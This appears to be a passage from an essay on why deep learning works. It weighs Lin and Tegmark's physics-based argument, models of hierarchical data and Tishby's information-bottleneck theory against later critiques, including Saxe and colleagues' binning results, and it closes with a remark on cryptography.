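The chain of steps could supply the missing high degree, because degrees multiply when one step follows another. Five steps of degree 2 can produce a polynomial of degree 32. But a high degree does not guarantee that a deep network needs far fewer neurons than a single layer. Squaring a number x five times gives x³², which by Rolnick and Tegmark's formula takes only 33 neurons in a single layer. Multiplying 32 different numbers in pairs also takes five steps of degree 2, but a single layer needs over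 four billion neurons to do it, because the product combines many separate inputs.

So the argument needs evidence that recognizing a cat is more like computing the product than the repeated square. Lin and Tegmark cite work by Hrushikesh Mhaskar, Tomaso Poggio and others on tree-like functions, for which depth seems to give an exponential advantage. Rolnick and Tegmark describe that advantage more cautiously, as a comparison with the best known upper bounds for shallow networks. Neither paper shows that image recognition has this form. The hierarchy can connect the two halves of the argument only under an assumption about the data that needs testing.

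### Objections about the data

In *In What Sense Does Deep Learning Reflect the Laws of Physics?*, Goertzel accepted the basic idea, having argued some years earlier that a mind with limited resources does best if its internal structure matches that of its world. He mainly objected that self-organizing systems produce many patterns that lack the properties Lin and Tegmark list. On this view, networks do best on sensory data, which physical law shapes most directly, and less well on things made by minds and societies.

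The later success of language models counts against that last prediction and also makes physics a less natural explanation, since people write text. Lin and Tegmark expected drawings, text and music to resemble the natural data that inspired them much more than they resemble random functions, which is surely right but a very weak claim.

The philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025) agree in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that networks work partly because of what the world is like, but they doubt that the functions networks learn are simple. They think networks detect correlations among many pixels at once, which are likely to be complicated, and that the link from Hamiltonians to image recognition needs more argument. They prefer to start from measured statistics. In the 1990s Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey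 park and found that the variations in brightness followed the same statistical law at every scale.

This complicates Cranmer's objection to renormalization, because photographs can be statistically self-similar even though faces are not made of smaller faces. But the scaling law does not explain recognition, because it describes pairs of pixels, and Batterman and Woodward themselves say that pairs are not enough to tell a cat from a dog.

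### What training finds

Lin and Tegmark distinguish what a network can represent, how many neurons it needs, and how quickly it can learn, and say their paper covers only the first two. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks memorized the labels. This does not contradict the counting argument, which concerns all possible images rather than a training set. But if networks can memorize random labels, a limit on what they can represent cannot fully explain their success on new images.

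Rolnick and Tegmark also say that their work addresses computing a function, not learning it. In its 2019 article on their work, Quanta Magazine reported that a task with 100 inputs takes 2¹⁰⁰ neurons in one layer but only 2¹⁰ over two layers. (Some copies omit the superscripts and print 2100 and 210.) The second figure is too low for the paper's construction, which splits the inputs into ten groups of ten, uses 2¹⁰ = 1,024 neurons to multiply each group, and uses another 1,024 to multiply the ten results. The total is 11,264 neurons, still far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰.

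The magazine also wrote that the pair trained networks to multiply polynomials. In the paper's experiment, the networks multiplied 20 numbers between 0 and 2, and deeper ones succeeded with far fewer neurons, roughly as the theory predicted. So training can find the efficient solution, at least for these inputs. The inputs average 1, so each one is correlated with the product, and training can start from that correlation. If each input is +1 or −1 at random, knowing 19 of them doesn't help predict the product of all 20. Computer scientists call this version of the task parity. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) cites recent proofs that parity is hard to learn by gradient descent, the stepwise training that backpropagation makes possible.

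*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proposes a criterion that fits both cases. A function can have a high degree in the original input and still be learnable if each layer exposes a simple, statistically detectable signal for the next. This is close to what is needed to connect Lin and Tegmark's two arguments, but it adds a condition about learning that they did not include.

### Models of hierarchical data

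Physicists have since tested the value of hierarchy on artificial data. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, in which each class corresponds to m interchangeable groups of high-level features, each feature corresponds to m interchangeable groups of smaller ones, and so on through L levels. The network receives only the smallest features and the class.

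Two-layer networks needed a significant fraction of all possible inputs to learn the task, a number that grows exponentially with input length. Deep networks needed about mᴸ examples per class. With eight classes, m = 8, L = 3 levels and features that split in pairs, a deep network needs about 4,096 of the 16,777,216 possible inputs. It needs so few because it learns to treat interchangeable groups as the same. This discards detail, as renormalization does, but the labels determine which detail is irrelevant. The advantage disappeared when Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep networks without letting them learn new features.

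This is better evidence for the hierarchy argument than the flattening theorems are, because it concerns training. But the rules linking the levels were random, so it is not evidence for the role of physics.

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, that a three-layer network can learn certain hierarchical functions from far fewer examples than shallower methods need. The network reduces the number of relevant variables, a process they compared to renormalization. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep network can learn the random hierarchy model from roughly mᴸ examples. Both proofs assume that the layers are trained one at a time, and the second also assumes that the network's connections match the tree in the data. The claim that shallow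 networks must fail on this model is still a conjecture.

Real data may not fit a tree structure so neatly. In *What's in a Tree?* (2026), Das, Cagnetta and colleagues fitted tree-structured models to a collection of simple stories. Given up to about eight tokens (words or pieces of words), the trees predicted the next token about as well as the best models did. Given more text, deep transformers, the networks behind current language models, did better. The researchers caution that poor training of the trees could explain the gap, so the result supports a tree structure over short stretches of text but doesn't settle whether it holds over longer ones.

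Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a broader claim that does not depend on physics. They show that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is a composition of simple functions that each depend on only a few inputs, and they argue that deep networks succeed by exploiting this structure. But ciphers have this structure too, so it cannot explain why networks learn some tasks and not others. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge that important questions about learnability remain open.

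Many theorists now put training first. In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues predicted in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a "learning mechanics" would describe how a network's weights change during training, much as mechanics describes moving bodies. They call the question of what models can represent one of the field's earliest. They take methods from physics, such as solvable special cases and simple empirical laws, but do not use physics to explain why data are easy to learn. Lin and Tegmark had proposed a simple characterization of the data ten years earlier, but Simon and colleagues write that the distributions "have defied simple characterization".

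## The information bottleneck: learning as discarding detail

Lin and Tegmark set aside the question of what training does to a network. Tishby argued that during training, the network learns to discard details that do not help it predict the label.

### From renormalization to the bottleneck

Wolchover traces the idea to the 1980s, when Tishby was thinking about speech recognition. A listener has to pick out a spoken word despite the speaker's accent, intonation and any mumbling. Claude Shannon had founded information theory by measuring information without regard to its meaning, but Tishby thought the same mathematics could define relevance. The relevant part of a signal is whatever helps predict another variable, such as the word. In 1999 Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek turned this definition into an optimization problem.

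The information bottleneck had no major application until 2014, when Tishby read Mehta and Schwab's paper while undergoing chemotherapy for pancreatic cancer. He came to see both renormalization and deep learning as compression that keeps what is relevant. This view doesn't require photographs to look alike at every scale, so it avoids Cranmer's objection. It also allows relevance to be defined by the label, as Lin and Tegmark later demanded. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) then proposed treating the layers of a deep network as successive compressions of its input.

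### The principle

Let X be the input, Y the label, and T a representation of X, such as the activations of one layer. The information bottleneck chooses T to minimize

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where I is mutual information. Every bit that T keeps about the input adds to the total, every bit it holds about the label reduces it, and β sets how much a bit about the label is worth.

For example, suppose the input is three tosses of a fair coin and the label is the result of the first toss.

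| What T stores | I(X;T) in bits | I(T;Y) in bits | Total if β = 2 | Total if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three tosses | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| The first toss | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When β is 2, the best of these choices is to store the first toss and discard the others. When β is 0.5, the best choice is to store nothing, because the penalty for storing the label exceeds the reward for it. If the input only makes some labels more likely than others, the best T keeps more detail as β rises. The best representations form a curve, the information bottleneck bound, which gives the most label information that any T can hold for a given amount of input information. Tishby proposed plotting each layer of a network against this curve and watching the layer move during training.

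### The 2017 experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, used networks small enough to measure directly. Each input was a string of 12 binary digits, which allowed 4,096 possible inputs, and a fixed rule labeled each one 0 or 1. Quanta's figure of 282 connections matches a network in the paper with layers of 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 units. They trained 50 copies of the network, each starting from different random weights, for up to 10,000 passes through the training data.

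The hidden units used the tanh function, whose output levels off at −1 and +1. To estimate the information in a layer, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins, noted which bin each unit's activation fell into for every input, and calculated the mutual information from the counts.

When they trained on 85% of the inputs, they saw two phases. In the fitting phase, which took a few hundred passes, the layers gained information about the label. In the much longer compression phase, the layers lost information about the input, while their information about the label mostly kept rising. The layers ended up close to the bottleneck bound.

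Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to noise in training. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the best change to the weights from a small batch of examples. At first the estimates from different batches are similar, and the weights move steadily in one direction. Once the error is small, the differences between the estimates are larger than their average, and the weights wander at random. The pair argued that this wandering erases every detail of the input that the network does not need for a low training error. They believed the resulting compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

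They also used it to explain why extra layers shorten training, a different benefit from the reduction in neurons that Lin and Tegmark described. The time random wandering takes grows exponentially with the amount of compression, so dividing the compression among layers is faster. If six units of compression take e⁶ steps (about 403) in a single layer, three layers that compress by two units each need 3e² (about 22). In their experiments, a network with six hidden layers had captured all the label information after 400 passes, while one with a single hidden layer had not done so after 10,000.

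One result in the paper already complicated the link from compression to generalization. When the networks trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed most of the overfitting to that phase. Quanta did not mention this result.

The paper's only test on a standard problem, recognizing handwritten digits, measured the training noise, not information. Wolchover described a newer, unpublished test on the same 60,000 images, using a network with 330,000 connections. Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv reported that the network went through both phases, with an even sharper transition, and reached the bound. "I'm completely convinced now that this is a general phenomenon," Tishby said.

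### The challenge from Saxe and colleagues

Andrew Saxe, a Harvard neuroscientist whose doubts Wolchover had quoted, published a detailed challenge the next year, *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018). He and his colleagues reproduced the two phases using Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own code. They then replaced tanh with one of the most widely used functions, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. The networks still learned the task, but the compression phase disappeared.

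A model with a single hidden unit shows why. With a small weight, every tanh activation lies near zero, in a few bins. As the weight grows, the activations spread over more bins and the measured information rises. With a very large weight, nearly every activation is close to −1 or +1, so the activations occupy only two bins and the measured information falls to about one bit. A ReLU has no upper limit, so its activations keep spreading and the measured information keeps rising. Weights usually grow during training, and that growth alone is enough to make the measured information rise and then fall in a tanh network.

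Saxe and colleagues also found every combination of compression and generalization.

| Network | Information about the input fell late in training | Performed well on new data |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, original experiment | Yes | Yes |
| tanh, trained on 30% of the data | Yes | Less well, with modest overfitting |
| ReLU | No | Yes |
| Linear units, first setting | No | Yes |
| Linear units, second setting | No | No |

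To test the role of noise, they computed each weight update from the whole training set, which removes the randomness. The tanh networks still compressed. The shift from steady movement to noisy gradients also appeared in networks that did not compress, including some trained on handwritten digits. This undercuts the digit test in the 2017 paper, where Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had taken the shift as sufficient for compression.

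Saxe and colleagues found more support for the intuition behind the theory, that learning involves discarding irrelevant detail. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, 70 of which were pure noise. The network's information about those 70 fell while it was learning from the other 30, but its total information about the input did not fall. A network can therefore learn to ignore irrelevant inputs without a separate compression phase.

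### Tishby's reply

In Quanta, Tishby had answered Saxe's early doubts by saying that the networks Saxe studied differed from standard ones. That answer does not address experiments with ReLUs. During the public review of the 2018 paper, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that Saxe's team "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen recount in *Information Bottleneck* (2021). Saxe's team tried two other estimators and still did not find the phases, though another group later saw them in a ReLU network using its own estimator.

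Later experiments were split. Of the 21 studies that Lorenzen and colleagues list from a 2020 review, six observed compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results. One of the six that found none was by Shwartz-Ziv himself and Alex Alemi, the Google researcher who had praised the theory in Quanta's article. They studied infinitely wide networks, for which they could calculate the information.

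### What the bins measured

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explained much of the disagreement. Both sides had measured the mutual information between the input and a layer's activations, which cannot change in a tanh network. Since tanh always increases, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations. If 4,096 equally likely inputs map to 4,096 different activations, the activations identify the input, and the true mutual information is 12 bits before, during and after training.

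The binned estimate can still fall. If a unit's activations are spread evenly over the 30 bins early in training, the estimate for that unit is 4.9 bits. If training then pushes half of the activations close to −1 and half close to +1, they fill two bins equally and the estimate drops to 1 bit. But the next layer still receives values such as 0.9991 and 0.9992 as different numbers. The information is lost only when the researcher sorts the values into bins.

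The bins do track clustering, the tendency of inputs with the same label to produce similar activations. Goldfeld and colleagues studied clustering by building networks that add a little random noise to each hidden unit as part of their normal operation. The noise erases very small differences between activations, which makes mutual information meaningful. In a noisy version of the 2017 network, mutual information fell as the clusters tightened. When the team constrained the weights so that the units did not saturate, the compression vanished and test accuracy rose slightly, from 97% to 98%. This is evidence against the claim that compression causes generalization. But they also found compression in linear units and in a variant of the ReLU, so saturation is not its only cause, although Saxe's simplest model might suggest that it is.

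Lorenzen and colleagues instead trained networks whose activations could take only 256 values. Because the rounding was part of the network, they could calculate the information exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment. On the 2017 task, the last hidden layer also compressed when the network used tanh units, but no hidden layer compressed when it used ReLUs. So compression can be real in a network that rounds its values, and Saxe's team was right that it depends on the type of unit.

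Lorenzen and colleagues' results on handwritten digits matter more for practical networks. They saw hidden layers compress only when the data had to pass through a layer of two units, which limited accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks were more than 95% accurate and lost almost no information before the output. Discarding information in the hidden layers therefore cannot explain the wider networks' accuracy, although these networks may still rearrange the information so that the label is easier to read off.

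### Compression and generalization since then

In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) used bins that adapt to the range of the activations. They found compression without saturation, but the amount varied widely with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalization.

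Tishby also promised, in the abstract of his lecture *Information Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), to prove an "input-compression bound" on how well networks generalize. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues stated a version in 2019: the gap between training error and test error is at most about √(2^I(X;T) / 2n) for n training examples. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues point out in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) that the proof was incomplete and that the bound fails when the network learns T from the same data.

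The bound can fail, for example, with a layer that outputs the correct label for each of 10,000 training examples and an arbitrary 0 or 1 for every other input. This layer keeps at most one bit about the input, so the bound predicts a gap of less than two percentage points. The actual gap is about 50 points, because the network has memorized its training set and is right only about half the time on other inputs.

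Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a bound that allows for this. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the gap is at most about

√[(I(X;T|Y) + I(encoder;S)) / n]

The first term is the information T keeps about the input beyond what the label gives. The second measures how much the encoder (the layers that produce T) depends on the particular training set S, and it is large for the network that memorizes. A network in which both terms are small will generalize. Kawaguchi and colleagues say this is "not the only or necessary way" to generalize, which is a much weaker claim than Tishby's.

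They also trained 540 networks on small photographs. The sum of the two terms correlated at 0.85 with the actual gap, against 0.72 for the best measure of T alone. When they compared only the ranking of the networks, the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.86 and 0.85. These results support a link between compression and generalization, but they do not show which causes the other, and the team had to add noise to the activations to measure the information.

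*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates the theory and accepts the finding that ReLU networks generalize well without a compression phase. It attributes the compression in tanh networks to the randomness that researchers introduce when they measure it.

### How Quanta handled the theory

With the headline *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning*, Quanta promised an explanation of the whole field. The evidence came from experiments on very small networks and a digit test that nobody outside Tishby's group could check. The excitement did not start with Quanta, since the 2017 paper had a similar title and Hinton had told Tishby that the idea might answer "a really major puzzle". But the paper had still not appeared in a peer-reviewed venue when Shwartz-Ziv (2022) submitted his dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*.

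The article was more balanced than the one from 2014, which quoted no critic. Wolchover wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the bottleneck governs all deep learning. She reported Saxe's point that some very large networks generalize without a long compression phase, because programmers stop their training early. Brenden Lake, a psychologist at New York University, told her that children can learn a new letter from one example, without anything like a long compression phase.

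Both doubts were about how far the theory extends. The article presented the two phases themselves as a discovery, without explaining that the information was estimated using bins or that the units were of one particular type. It also stated as fact that random changes to the weights are "effectively the same as compressing" the input. The theory was soon challenged on these points. The full results from Saxe's team came after the article, but a reader who knew about the bins would have had some reason for caution.

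### Tishby's remark about cryptography

Tishby said the theory gives "a complete characterization of the problems that can be learned". In his view, networks suit problems such as vision and speech, where removing noise from the input leaves the answer unchanged, but not problems where changing one variable can change the whole answer. He did not think deep learning would ever help him break cryptographic codes, for example.

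The prediction was wrong if taken literally. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a language model, found a better attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model found a symmetry in the mathematical lattice behind the scheme that halves its effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed the scheme.

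Tishby, however, was describing networks that classify noisy inputs. Such a network would have to learn to map, say, encrypted messages directly to their contents, and the HAWK attack is not evidence that a network can do this. Claude read the published research, reasoned about the mathematics, and wrote and ran programs to test its ideas. An ordinary program does the exact calculations that recover a HAWK key.
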